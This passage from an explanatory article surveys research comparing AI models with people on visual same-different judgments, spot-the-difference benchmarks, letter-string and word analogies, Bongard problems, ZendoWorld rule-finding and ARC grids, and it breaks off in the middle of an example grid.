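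A network with a separate detector for each of 100 shapes could learn, one shape at a time, that two copies of a shape count as "same". But it could not apply what it had learned to a 101st shape. To judge sameness in general, it has to compare one part of the image with another, whatever shapes they contain.

Later networks still had this problem at first. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) describes a 2022 study by Guillermo Puebla and Jeffrey Bowers, who found that networks did well on images like those they were trained on but much worse on images that looked substantially different, even though the relation was the same. Larger and deeper networks had the same trouble.

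The results changed mainly because researchers trained the networks differently. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) studied networks that had already learned from large collections of images and were then trained further on same-different pairs. Both convolutional networks and vision transformers then judged new objects of the same kind correctly, and some of the transformers were also nearly perfect on images of a quite different kind. In the 2025 study, ordinary convolutional networks learned the relation when trained on many small tasks with a method that rewarded learning new tasks quickly. The failures of 2018 were therefore not a permanent limit on neural networks.

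### Which colour goes with which shape?

Sameness is harder to judge when a picture contains several objects, because a system must track which attribute belongs to which object. Researchers call this the binding problem. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) gives the example of distinguishing a red square and a blue circle from a blue square and a red circle. A list of attributes cannot tell the two pictures apart, because it is "red, blue, square, circle" for both. The list of labels for the dog fight had the same defect, since it could not show which dog took the bone.

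The number of possible mix-ups grows quickly with the number of colours and shapes. There are 6 ways to pair three colours with three shapes, using each once, and 120 ways to pair five with five. All 120 pictures would give the same list of colours and shapes.

Objects that share attributes cause further trouble. If a picture contains a red square, a red circle and a blue square, "the red one" could mean either of two objects, and so could "the square". A system that detects both colours and both shapes but loses track of which go together may report a blue circle that isn't there.

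*Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024) tested models on pictures built from such combinations. The models made more mistakes listing every object in a picture when it contained more trios like the one above. They also struggled to find a target that shared its colour with some objects and its shape with others, and did worse as the number of objects grew. They easily found a target with a unique colour, even among many objects. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) reports the same general pattern across several studies, with accuracy dropping noticeably when objects are cluttered or share features.

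People make binding errors too. In experiments by the psychologist Anne Treisman in the early 1980s, people who saw coloured letters for a fraction of a second sometimes reported the colour of one letter with the shape of another. With more time, they can look at the letters one by one and match each colour to the right shape.

The models do have some means of binding. Assouel and colleagues found that several vision-language models keep track of objects by position. Roughly, the model tags each object with its location, regardless of what the object is, and uses the tag to look up the object's colour and shape. The researchers traced binding errors directly to failures in this tagging. The mechanism therefore seems unreliable rather than missing, and it may well improve with training.

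### Spotting the difference

To compare two pictures, a viewer must also work out which object in one corresponds to which object in the other. *VLM-SubtleBench* (Kim, Lee and Park, March 2026) tested this with about 11,700 questions on pairs of very similar images, including street scenes, aerial photographs, chest X-rays and simple drawn shapes. A question might ask in which image an apple is peeled more, or which way the camera moved. People answered a random tenth of the questions and got 95.5% right. The best of the 12 models, GPT-5-thinking, got 77.8%.

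The gap depended heavily on the kind of difference:

| Kind of difference | Random guessing | People | GPT-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of an emotion in a face | 50.0% | 93.0% | 93.1% |
| An object appears or disappears | 23.2% | 97.0% | 85.4% |
| Colour, size or another attribute | 35.9% | 92.0% | 83.6% |
| Camera position | 42.1% | 98.0% | 68.5% |
| Which image came first | 50.0% | 93.0% | 60.2% |
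| How an object moved or turned | 36.6% | 95.0% | 59.9% |

The model matched people at comparing facial expressions but was only a little better than guessing at putting two moments in order. All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may have narrowed the gap shown in the table.

*VDiff-Bench* (Wan, Zheng and Chang, 2026) tested somewhat newer models in September 2026. Each of its 1,756 questions shows two images and four statements. One statement describes a real difference, two describe plausible but false ones, and the last says that there is no difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 89.6%. Several models got every question right when the difference was a layer of faint visual noise, but none got more than 79.6% right when an object had appeared or vanished.

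Wan and colleagues give no human score, so it is hard to tell from these results how AI compares with people. The way the statements are written also gives clues to the answers. A method that used only the capitalization and punctuation of the four statements, without the images, got 61.2% on the questions about objects appearing or vanishing. GPT-5.4 got 61.7% on the same questions with the images. It may not have used those clues, but its score in that category is weak evidence that it saw the difference.

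"No difference" is also always a wrong answer in this test, so the test cannot detect whether a model would report changes in identical pictures. *DiffSpot* (2026) has models look for differences between two versions of a web page and includes 500 identical pairs to catch such false reports.

The widest gap came from puzzles for children. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, January 2026) tested models on 388 visual questions based on children's books and tests of visual development. The tasks included following a tangled line to its end, counting the blocks in a pile and finding the odd one out. Sixteen adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, averaged 94.1%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, and GPT-5.2 scored 34.4%. On 20 questions that children also took, the Gemini model scored about 20 points below six-year-olds.

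On a task that required finding identical figures among very similar ones, the best model scored 26.5% and adults scored 80%. A network trained specifically to judge whether two shapes match can do so very well, but this general-purpose model usually failed to pick out the matching figures in a crowded puzzle.

Scores on BabyVision then rose quickly. *Kimi K3*, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in mid-2026, scored 85.7% when it could use the programming language Python, according to its Hugging Face page. The best competing model in the same comparison scored 90.5%, close to the adults' 94.1%.

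There are reasons to be careful with these figures. A developer reported them for its own model and its competitors, and several of BabyVision's creators work at that company. The puzzles had also been public for months. With Python, a model can write code to crop, enlarge or measure parts of a picture, whereas the January scores were for models answering directly. Still, the best AI systems no longer see worse than small children, at least on these puzzles and with such tools.

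The newest models have been tested on a related but different skill, reading specialized charts such as survival curves and contour maps. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page gives scores for three models that appeared in September 2026: 71.6% for Gemini 4 Argon, 71% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. Reading one chart doesn't require comparing two pictures, so these scores don't show how well a model would spot a difference.

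### What people miss

People are not perfect at these tasks either. In BabyVision, adults scored 87.5% at finding the odd one out. On the 402 spatial reasoning problems of *11Plus-Bench* (2025), human participants scored 72%, 87% and 85%, while the open-source models did about as well as random guessing.

People do much worse when they can't see both pictures at once, or don't know to look for a change. Psychologists call this change blindness. In 1997, Ronald Rensink, Kevin O'Regan and James Clark showed people a photograph and an altered copy in alternation, with a blank screen between them for less than a tenth of a second. The changes were often large, such as an object vanishing, yet people could need ten seconds or more to find them. Without the blank, they usually saw the change almost immediately, because it looked like a sudden movement and drew their eyes.

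Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin found the same weakness outside the laboratory in 1998. An experimenter stopped pedestrians on a university campus to ask for directions. While they talked, two people carrying a door walked between them, and a different experimenter replaced the first while the door blocked the pedestrian's view. Only 7 of the 15 pedestrians noticed that they were now talking to someone else.

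These experiments suggest that people keep far less detail from one view to the next than they think. They find a change by paying attention to the thing that changed, and can easily miss a large change elsewhere.

Simple software has no such difficulty if both pictures come from the same fixed position. It subtracts the brightness of each point in one picture from the brightness of the same point in the other. With brightness running from 0 to 255, a short row of points might look like this:

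```
First picture      90   90   90  200  200
Second picture     90   90   97  200  200
Difference          0    0    7    0    0
```

Few people would notice that the third point is slightly brighter, but the program will always detect it. Astronomers subtract images of the same patch of sky to find exploding stars, and software testers compare screenshots in much the same way. Machines have been better than people at this kind of comparison for decades.

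The advantage disappears if the camera moves. If the scene stays the same but everything in the second picture shifts one point to the left, the row becomes 90, 90, 200, 200, and the third point differs by 110. The program then reports a large difference at every edge in the picture. Subtraction works only when corresponding parts are in the same place. A person comparing two photographs of a kitchen taken from slightly different angles first matches the cup in one with the cup in the other, then checks whether it has moved.

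### Perception or reasoning?

A model can get a comparison wrong because it failed to detect something in the picture or because it reasoned incorrectly from what it detected. Kim and colleagues ran several experiments that help separate these two causes.

One experiment varied the picture but kept the question the same. GPT-4o was shown two drawings and asked which object had appeared or disappeared. It was nearly always right with four objects or fewer, but its accuracy fell below 60% with more than 32. When a shape changed in brightness, the model needed a change of about 25% to score above 70%, and at 5% it was roughly guessing. The reasoning was no harder in the difficult versions, so these errors came mostly from perception.

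GPT-5-main got 71.3% on the whole test. Having it reason before answering raised this only to 73.1%, compared with 95.5% for people. Having it describe the differences first lowered the score slightly, to 71.0%. It often wrote that there was no difference and then got the final answer wrong.

Help with seeing was more useful for some questions. When software drew boxes around the areas that had changed most, the model's score on objects appearing or disappearing rose from 75.4% to 86.5%, evidently because the boxes marked where to look. But the boxes hardly changed its overall score, partly because they were often in the wrong place when the brightness or quality of the whole image changed.

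Wan and colleagues found a similar split in Grok 4.3. It scored 96.4% on differences in movement or pose but only 5.3% on visual noise, far below chance. Across all the questions about low-level changes (noise, texture, brightness and overall colour), it answered that the pictures were the same 48% of the time. Poor reasoning seems an unlikely cause, since noticing noise takes very little reasoning.

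Chen and colleagues argue that models fail on BabyVision because they turn a picture into words too early and lose details that words don't capture well. In one puzzle, a Gemini model had to find the missing piece of a pattern. It described the pieces as having a "shoulder" or a narrow "neck" and chose the wrong one, whereas a person would see which outline fitted.

This explanation is plausible, but a model's written reasoning may not match how it reached the answer. Chen and colleagues also tested image generators, which could answer by drawing on the picture instead of describing it. The best of them solved only 18.3% of a version of the test adapted for drawing. The two versions are not directly comparable, but the result suggests that putting pictures into words is not the only problem.

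Seeing objects more clearly would not close the whole gap. A model can see every object in two frames and still not know how one scene would turn into the other. To tell which frame came first, it may need to know that a boat cutting through the water is moving forwards. On questions about the order of events, GPT-5-main scored slightly lower with the boxes (51.1%) than without them (53.6%). Extra training on 1,300 examples raised the overall score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, by about ten points, but its score on the order of events by only 2.3.

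## Matching the relations in two situations

Most of these difficulties disappear when both situations are described in text. A model that reads that a boat is moving forwards doesn't have to infer the movement from the shape of the wake, so it can start by pairing the parts of one situation with the parts of the other. Much of what researchers know about how language models make these pairings comes from one-line puzzles.

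### A puzzle with four strings of letters

If abc changes to abd, what should ijk change to? Most people answer ijl. They notice that only the last letter changed, from c to the next letter, d. They also notice that k has the same place in ijk as c has in abc, so they change k to the next letter, l.

Other answers are possible. Someone who describes the change as "replace the last letter with d" gets ijd, and someone who describes it as "replace every c with d" leaves ijk unchanged because it has no c. All of these descriptions fit the example, but people usually prefer the one that relies on relations such as "next", as we would expect from structure-mapping theory. Researchers generally count the answer it gives as correct.

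Douglas Hofstadter proposed these puzzles in the 1980s, and he and Melanie Mitchell wrote a program called Copycat to solve them. Copycat ran many small procedures that each examined part of the strings and proposed a relation or grouping, such as that b follows a, that i, j and k form a run, or that k corresponds to c. It chose the next procedure partly at random, but each discovery changed the odds, so once it had found a few successors, it was more likely to look for others. When proposals conflicted, it usually discarded the weaker ones. On ijk, it typically ended up with two runs of letters, a pairing of c with k, and the rule "replace the last letter with its successor", which gives ijl.

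Unlike the Structure-Mapping Engine, Copycat built its own descriptions, but only for short strings of letters. Hofstadter and Mitchell gave it the order of the alphabet and concepts such as "successor" and "last".

Now suppose the alphabet runs in this order:

```
xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse
```

Suppose that k comes right after l in a new alphabet, and t comes right after z. If xyl changes to xyk, then bfz should change to bft. The relations are the same as in the first puzzle, and anyone who can find a letter in the alphabet can solve it. Copycat could not have solved it unless somebody had rewritten its alphabet. A language model can read the new alphabet in the question, but researchers disagreed for years about how well models can use it.

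### GPT-3 against students

The dispute began when Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu published *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). They tested GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, on letter strings, word analogies, stories and a new kind of puzzle called digit matrices, without training it on any of these tasks. In a digit matrix, the solver has to fill in the empty cell:

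```
[2] [3] [4]
[3] [4] [5]
[4] [5] [ ]
```

The answer is 6, because the digits rise by one along each row. Harder matrices combine up to three rules. Webb, Holyoak and Lu invented this task so that it could not have been in GPT-3's training data.

GPT-3 outperformed the human participants on the digit matrices. It also beat the average score of 57 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, on most types of letter-string problem. People did better than both GPT-3 and the newer GPT-4 on the stories. The three researchers concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy, although nobody had designed it to.

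In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) objected that GPT-3 might have learned to solve letter-string puzzles from its training data, since many web pages discuss them. They also doubted that a test designed for people measures the same ability in a language model. To make the puzzles less familiar, they used the shuffled alphabet above and increased the step from one letter to two. For example, if xylk changes to xylb, then tnjr should change to tnja.

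The 121 University of Washington students who took the test did about as well on the altered problems as on the originals. GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six problem types. It still did well on the other two, removing a repeated letter and putting letters in order. Hodel and West point out that these two only require the solver to delete or rearrange letters already in the question.

### Altered letters, digits and stories

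Mitchell, who co-created Copycat, then ran a larger test with Lewis. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024), they altered the letter strings, digit matrices and stories, reasoning that a solver who relies on abstract relations should do about equally well on the original and altered versions. They left out word analogies because language models solve these easily.

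For the letter strings, they shuffled between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet or replaced it with a list of symbols. They gave 263 people 14 problems each. On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse with the altered ones, especially the symbols.

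People did much worse when the second string differed from the first in an additional way, such as having every letter doubled or running backwards. With one such difference, people got 36% right and GPT-4 got 27%. With three, people got 26% and GPT-4 got 20%. So people's large advantage over GPT-4, and their consistent performance across alphabets, were mostly limited to the easiest puzzles.

Lewis and Mitchell altered the digit matrices by moving the empty cell to a random position or replacing the digits with symbols, and tested 301 people on ten problems each.

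| | Original matrices | Empty cell moved | Digits replaced with symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 77% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 48% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 48% | 79% |

The models beat people on the original matrices and on the symbols, but lost 33 points when the empty cell moved. In the matrix above, this would be like hiding the 4 at the top right instead of the 6 at the bottom right, which leaves the rule unchanged. GPT-4 understood the format, since it correctly said where the empty cell was in all nine positions of a simple matrix. GPT-3.5 was correct for six. Perhaps the models were better at continuing a pattern, which is enough when the empty cell comes last, than at using it to fill a gap in the middle.

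Lewis told the University of Amsterdam that the models' reasoning was "less about true abstract understanding and more about pattern matching". Her results with moved cells support this, but the results with symbols count against a simple version of it, in which the models had only memorized sequences of digits. In that case, replacing the digits should have lowered their performance far more than it did.

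The stories came from a set of 18 problems by Gentner and colleagues in which surface similarity and structural similarity conflict. In one problem, a mule sees some pears, suspects they are rotten and wants to get a few to find out, but can't reach them and is disappointed. The solver has to choose which of two stories about a girl in a record shop matches the mule's. In one, she suspects that some records are bad and wants to buy them to check, but can't afford them. In the other, she wants the records, can't afford them, and then tells herself that they are probably boring. Both stories have the same girl, shop and records, so the solver has to choose by the order of causes. The first story matches, whereas in the second the girl doubts the records because she can't have them.

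GPT-4 chose correctly in 31 of 36 trials (86%), compared with 78% for 245 people who did six problems each. But GPT-4 got all 18 right when the correct story came first and only 13 of 18 when it came second, while people scored 78% in both orders. Lewis and Mitchell also noticed that the correct stories often followed the original sentence by sentence, which gave solvers a clue unrelated to causes. After they reworded the correct stories to remove this clue, GPT-4 fell to 72% and people to 70%.

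The effect of order is a real flaw, because swapping two stories doesn't change which one is analogous. Even so, GPT-4's average score was at least as high as people's both before and after the rewording. Webb, Holyoak and Lu had found that people did better on the same stories, so whether people or GPT-4 score higher seems to depend on which people take part and which version of the model they are compared with. With only 18 stories, Lewis and Mitchell could not tell whether the rewording really lowered GPT-4's scores more than people's.

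### Was the problem counting?

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) proposed a different explanation for the failures with shuffled alphabets. They argued that solving these problems requires working out each letter's position in the list, and that language models are known to be bad at counting. A model might therefore work out the analogy correctly but get the letters' positions wrong.

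To test this, they used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run computer code. In one problem, qahv changes to qahm, and the model has to change kwbf in the same way. GPT-4 wrote code to look up the positions of the letters in the shuffled alphabet. The code counted from zero and put q, a, h and v at 12, 13, 14 and 15, and m at 17. Since m is two places after v, GPT-4 moved the last letter of kwbf forward two places, from f at 6 to t at 8, and answered kwbt.

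GPT-4 did about as well as people with code and much worse without it. Webb and colleagues compared it with 99 people on problems with a step of one letter and with 97 on problems with a step of two, which people found significantly harder. They got nearly the same result when they repeated the test with a newly shuffled alphabet, so GPT-4 had probably not memorized the answers.

GPT-4 with code did about as well as people, but it still made 50 errors on 120 problems. Nine of the errors came from the ten problems in which it had to extend a sequence by a step of two. In those nine, it assumed that the step was one instead of using code to measure it. In 23 of the 50 errors, it applied a different rule that also fitted the example. For instance, if xklyw changes to xylkw, the letters may have moved into alphabetical order, or the second and fourth letters may have changed places. A similar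 share of people's errors were of this kind.

This experiment showed that GPT-4 could find and apply the relations in an unfamiliar alphabet, but it did not isolate the effect of counting. Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only its answer, while the version with code worked through each problem at length, so some of the improvement may have come from writing out the steps.

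Lewis and Mitchell also reject the idea that solvers need to count. A person doesn't have to know that z is the eighth letter of the shuffled alphabet to see that t comes after it. When they asked GPT-4 directly for the next or previous letter in their altered alphabets, it was right at least 97% of the time, yet it still did badly on the analogies. This is a strong reply for steps of one letter, but the counting explanation is more plausible for longer steps, where keeping one's place matters more.

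Counting also can't explain why GPT-4 did worse when the empty cell moved or when the correct story came second, so the critics were right that these early models' performance depended heavily on how a problem was presented. But a low score on an altered puzzle doesn't prove that a model can't reason by analogy, as Webb and colleagues rightly argued, and the results with code are hard to explain without some ability to do so.

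### Children against four models from 2024

In December 2025, the University of Amsterdam announced that children had "easily defeated AI" at a reasoning challenge. The announcement concerned a study by Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* They gave letter-string puzzles to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four language models, and ran each model about as many times as there were adults. Everyone began with the ordinary Latin alphabet, then moved on to Greek letters and finally to a list of symbols, with five puzzles in each. The first symbol puzzle was:

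```
List:      * @ % ! ^ # ~ $ { ? = :
Example:   * @   changes to   * %
Question:  ~ $   changes to   ?
```

The answer is `~ {`, because the last symbol moves one place along the list.

| | Latin letters | Greek letters | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
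| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

On the Latin alphabet, GPT-4o did nearly as well as adults, and three of the four models beat the children. On the symbols, the models averaged 34%, about half the children's score. The children did no worse with symbols they had never used as an alphabet, though their small gains from one alphabet to the next were not statistically significant.

In further tests, all four models could repeat a symbol when the puzzle called for it, which doesn't require knowing the order of the list, but they had trouble when they had to go back one place or forward two. Oddly, Claude 3.5's analogies got worse with symbols even though it could name a symbol's neighbours about as well as a letter's when asked directly. The models also made a kind of error that people never made. If ab changes to acc, the expected change for gh is gii, but the models sometimes copied the new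 letters and answered gcc. Such literal answers made up 5% to 21% of each model's total.

The study is good evidence about these four models, but all of them date from 2024. The university called them "today's leading AI models" at the end of 2025, when GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were already out. Stevenson and colleagues also limited each answer to ten tokens (words or pieces of words), which left room for an answer but not for the working that reasoning models rely on.

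Donvito and Lieto (2026) wrote in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* that the literature had no systematic assessment of systems as recent as GPT-5.2 on analogy and metaphor. The 2024 scores therefore shouldn't be treated as current. GPT-4 improved a great deal when it could write out its steps and run code, so a reasoning model would probably do much better on the symbols, but this is a guess until someone reports the test.

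### Newer models and longer stories

Some evidence on newer models comes from stories. In 2024, Zhivar Sourati and colleagues published a collection of short narratives in which two count as analogous if they illustrate the same proverb. Lewis and Mitchell report that people were substantially more accurate on these narratives than any of the models tested at the time, especially when the analogous ones had little in common on the surface.

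In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) turned the collection into a harder task. They gave each model one story and 20 candidates, and asked it to score how closely each candidate paralleled the first story. In one pair of analogous stories, an entrepreneur looks back on the hardships of starting a business, and a young presenter in a village grows stronger through repeated setbacks. The candidates also included stories that resembled the first on the surface but illustrated a different proverb.

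McGovern and colleagues scored the rankings by mean average precision, which is 1 when every analogous story ranks above every other candidate. Suppose that two of the 20 candidates are analogous and the model ranks them first and fourth. The top one story is analogous, a proportion of 1, and two of the top four are, a proportion of 0.5. The ranking's score is the average of these proportions, 0.75.

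GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored about 0.82. Given an analogous story and a non-analogous one, each model ranked the analogous story higher about 89% of the time. Two small Llama 3 models scored about 0.35 and ordered such pairs correctly about half the time, no better than chance. McGovern and colleagues did not test people on the same rankings, so their results can't show whether people are still ahead. They do show that the best models of late 2025 usually recognized a shared plot despite misleading surface details, and that conclusions from small models don't carry over to large ones.

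### Completing word analogies

People and models are easier to compare on word analogies such as "kitten is to cat as chick is to what?" A classic theory treats each word as a point in space and each relation as a step from one point to another. To complete the analogy, one takes the step from the first word to the second and repeats it from the third. If A, B and C are the points for the three given words, the answer is the word nearest to

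D = B − A + C

For example, suppose the first coordinate stands for age and the second for the kind of animal, with kitten at (1, 2), cat at (9, 2) and chick at (1, 5). The formula gives (9 − 1 + 1, 2 − 2 + 5) = (9, 5), which would be the point for chicken. The four points form a parallelogram, which gives the theory its name. Real systems use hundreds of coordinates, which they learn from text.

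Earlier research had found that people's answers often don't fit this formula, and that they frequently choose a word that is merely close to the third word. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, asked whether the theory was wrong or people were not very good at producing analogies. They gave six models 846 analogies that people had already completed. They then had 390 people rate a large sample of the completed analogies from 1 to 7 on how well they preserved the relation.

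The raters gave five of the six models higher average scores than they gave people. The largest advantage, for GPT-5-mini, was only 0.18 points, and the sixth model, Qwen3-32B, did about as well as people. Some of the models' answers scored higher than any human answer. For "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to what?", the models' answer "shock" scored 6.38, while the best human answer, "chaos", scored 5.62.

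The models' answers were rated higher mainly because people gave many poor answers, not because the models' best answers were better. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answer from each side, the models' advantage disappeared. A model is therefore a little more reliable than an average person at this task, but the most popular answer from a group of people is just as good. The ratings also depended on people recognizing better answers, which they seem able to do even when they fail to produce one.

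### What happens inside a model

A model can answer correctly without using the relation, since it may have learned only that two words often occur together. To check, researchers can examine the numbers the model computes before it answers. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer represents every word in its context as a long list of numbers.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, did this with analogies such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to George Orwell". They used three fairly small open models, Llama-2-13B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. They first removed any analogy that a model could complete without seeing the first pair, or for which it didn't know one or both of the facts, so the remaining errors came from handling the analogy rather than from missing knowledge.

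Lee and colleagues then copied the numbers for a word into a second prompt that led the model to describe them. In the middle and upper layers, the numbers for "Jane Austen" and "1984" contained information about those names whether or not the model answered correctly. But the researchers could recover the relation "author of" much more often when the answer was correct, which suggests that many errors happened because the model had not represented the relation well.

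Lee and colleagues tested this by replacing the first pair in failed analogies with a pair from an analogy of the same type that the model had solved. This corrected up to 38% of the wrong answers. For those still wrong, they copied the numbers for the second term, such as "Jane Austen", to the position of the word "as", which links the two pairs. This corrected up to 38% of the remaining errors. In these cases, the model seems to have had the information it needed in one place but failed to use it in another. The second figure may be too high, because they report the combination of layers that worked best.

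Lee and colleagues cite earlier research in which people found it hard to identify the relation but fairly easy to apply it to a new case once they had it. These models often struggled with both.

The relations "next" and "previous" may be especially hard for a model to represent in a general form. Stevenson and colleagues cite research by Gustaw Opiełka and others, who found that models represent "opposite of" in much the same way across different contexts, but not "next" or "previous". This could explain why a model can continue the ordinary alphabet but fail on a list of symbols.

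Lee and colleagues also looked for alignment between stories by pairing each word in one story with the word in the other whose numbers were most similar. They counted a pair only if each word was the other's best match. In one example, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs". When a model correctly chose the analogous story, that story had more of these matches with the original than a misleading lookalike did, and the difference was greatest in the middle layers. When the model chose wrongly, the lookalike had more matches in most layers.

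This resembles structural alignment, but the score only counts matching words and doesn't measure whether the relations between them correspond. The finding is also a correlation, since Lee and colleagues did not alter the matches to see whether the model's choice would change.

McGovern and colleagues looked for similarities that a model represents but leaves out of its answers. They used small Llama 3 models and Latin sermons by Augustine, which contain parallel phrases such as "health might be wounded, life might die". They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to find these phrases from the models' internal numbers. The probe scored 0.93 on the measure they used for the stories, while the models scored only 0.17 to 0.18 when asked directly.

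Parallel phrases in a sermon usually stand close together, and a method that used only the distance between phrases scored 0.98. The probe may also have relied largely on position, so its result does not establish that the models knew far more than they could express. McGovern and colleagues removed the position clue when they questioned the models, by putting the candidates in random order. On the stories, which were separate texts with no such clue, the probe and the models' own answers both scored about 0.35.

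## Finding the rule that unites or separates examples

Suppose six guests at a dinner fall ill and six do not. To find out why, a doctor has to find something true of all the ill guests and none of the others. Comparing two ill guests isn't enough, because any two people have many things in common. With each further guest, the doctor can rule some of these out.

Researchers usually test machines on this kind of problem with rules about simple shapes, so that a solver can't rely on outside knowledge, such as facts about food poisoning.

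### Six pictures against six

The Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard published 100 puzzles of this kind in 1967. Each has six small black-and-white pictures on the left and six on the right, and the solver has to say what separates the two sides. Here is a made-up example in the same style, with each picture reduced to the number of filled and outlined shapes in it:

| Picture | Left: filled | Left: outlined | Right: filled | Right: outlined |
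|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The rule is that the pictures on the left have more filled shapes than outlined ones, and the pictures on the right have fewer. A solver may first notice that every picture on the left contains a filled shape, but so do five of the six on the right. "Three or more filled shapes" fails because the second picture on the left has only two and the fourth on the right has three. The total number of shapes doesn't separate the sides either, because each side has a picture with nine. The rule compares two counts, so a solver who only listed the attributes of single shapes would never find it.

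In a real Bongard problem, the solver also has to work out what to count or measure. In one problem, the solver has to notice that each shape has a narrow neck, which is horizontal in the shapes on one side and vertical in those on the other. Early programs did badly on such problems. The best-known program, by Harry Foundalis, could reliably solve about 10, according to Mitchell's *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

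### Stating the rule or choosing it from a list

*Bongard in Wonderland* (Wüst, Woydt and colleagues, 2024) tested eight vision-language models on all 100 problems. The models first had to state the rule in words, then choose it from a list of all 100 rules, and finally choose it from a list of ten. The table shows how many problems four of the models solved.

| | Stating the rule | Choosing from 100 | Choosing from 10 |
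|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 43 | 57 | 91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 37 | 80 |
| GPT-4o | 25 | 23 | 68 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 7 | 6 | 37 |
| Random guessing | – | 1 | 10 |

When a model has only ten rules to choose from, it can often reject nine about triangles or spirals without understanding the correct one. A test that used only this format would have made o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, look nearly perfect.

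Wüst and colleagues also had 20 people state the rules for 99 of the problems. They solved about 47 on average, and the best solved 68. People and o1 were good at different problems. On problems about geometrical concepts, such as convex against concave shapes, o1 solved about 77% and people 54%. On spatial problems, no model solved 25%, while the best people solved more than 60%. In one of the easiest-looking problems, the shapes are on the right of each picture in one set and on the left in the other, but the models wrote about distorted shapes, symmetry and curved lines.

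Models could also state a rule without being able to apply it. When Wüst and colleagues gave the models the correct rule and asked which side each picture belonged to, the best model sorted all twelve pictures correctly in only 30 problems. Models also often suggested the right rule without recognizing that it was right. When asked to brainstorm, o1 included the correct rule among its suggestions for 72 problems, far more than it solved.

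A program can do some of that checking. Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026), in *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet propose several rules for each problem and write short programs to test them on the pictures. To separate elongated shapes from compact ones, for example, a program needs a cut-off for elongation, so the system tried different values and kept the one that best divided the examples. Claude solved 44 of the 99 problems alone and 51 with this help, slightly more than the average person. The five best people averaged about 63. The system had access to the solutions of other Bongard problems and to programs written for 59 of them.

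Claude may have remembered some answers, since the puzzles have been public for decades. Langenfeld and colleagues swapped the two sides of each problem and found that Claude sorted the pictures about as accurately as before (83.8% against 83.5%). This is evidence against Claude having only memorized which side each picture belongs on, but it could still have remembered a rule such as "elongated against compact" and applied it after the swap.

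### Choosing the next example

Bongard's solvers have to work with the twelve pictures they get, but a scientist can also choose what to look at next, and a good choice can save a lot of work. Suppose eight rules are still possible and all are equally likely. A new example that all eight classify the same way eliminates none of them, while one that fits four and not the other four eliminates half, whatever the answer. That provides one bit of information, and three such examples, each halving the rules that remain, are enough to identify the rule.

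*Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) tested this ability with a game about coloured blocks, wedges and pyramids. The player sees one scene that fits a hidden rule, such as "an odd number of pieces", and one that does not. The player then designs a new scene and predicts whether it fits. After a correct prediction, the player may guess the rule, and each wrong guess brings a counterexample. The game ends when the player finds the rule or has seen 30 scenes.

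Nineteen people played six of the games a total of 60 times and found the rule in 73.3% of those plays. GPT-5-mini found it 40% of the time on the same games. When they won, people and the model both took about eight turns on average. Seven out of ten people solved a game whose rule no AI agent found from the pictures.

Stronger models didn't do much better. On the full set of 22 games, GPT-5-mini won 44.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 45.5% and Claude Opus 4.8 only 18.2%. Replacing the pictures with written descriptions raised GPT-5-mini to 57.6%, so poor vision explains some but not most of its failures. GPT-5-mini also designed poor experiments. After about ten examples, its new scenes provided almost no information, and randomly generated scenes were more useful.

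People correctly predicted the answers for their own scenes only 53.9% of the time, barely better than chance. This may mean they were playing well, because players learn little from testing a scene whose answer they can already predict.

### Grids and the rules that change them

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few grids before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and an answer counts only if every cell is right. Chollet wanted the tasks to require little knowledge beyond objects, counting and simple geometry. People see coloured squares, while language models usually receive a digit for each colour. In this made-up task, each digit stands for a colour and each dot for an empty background cell:

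```
Demonstration 1         Demonstration 2         Test
input     output        input     output        input     output
2 2 . .   . . . .       . 4 . .   . . . .       7 7 7 7      ?
. . . .   . . . .       . . . .   . . . .       . . . .
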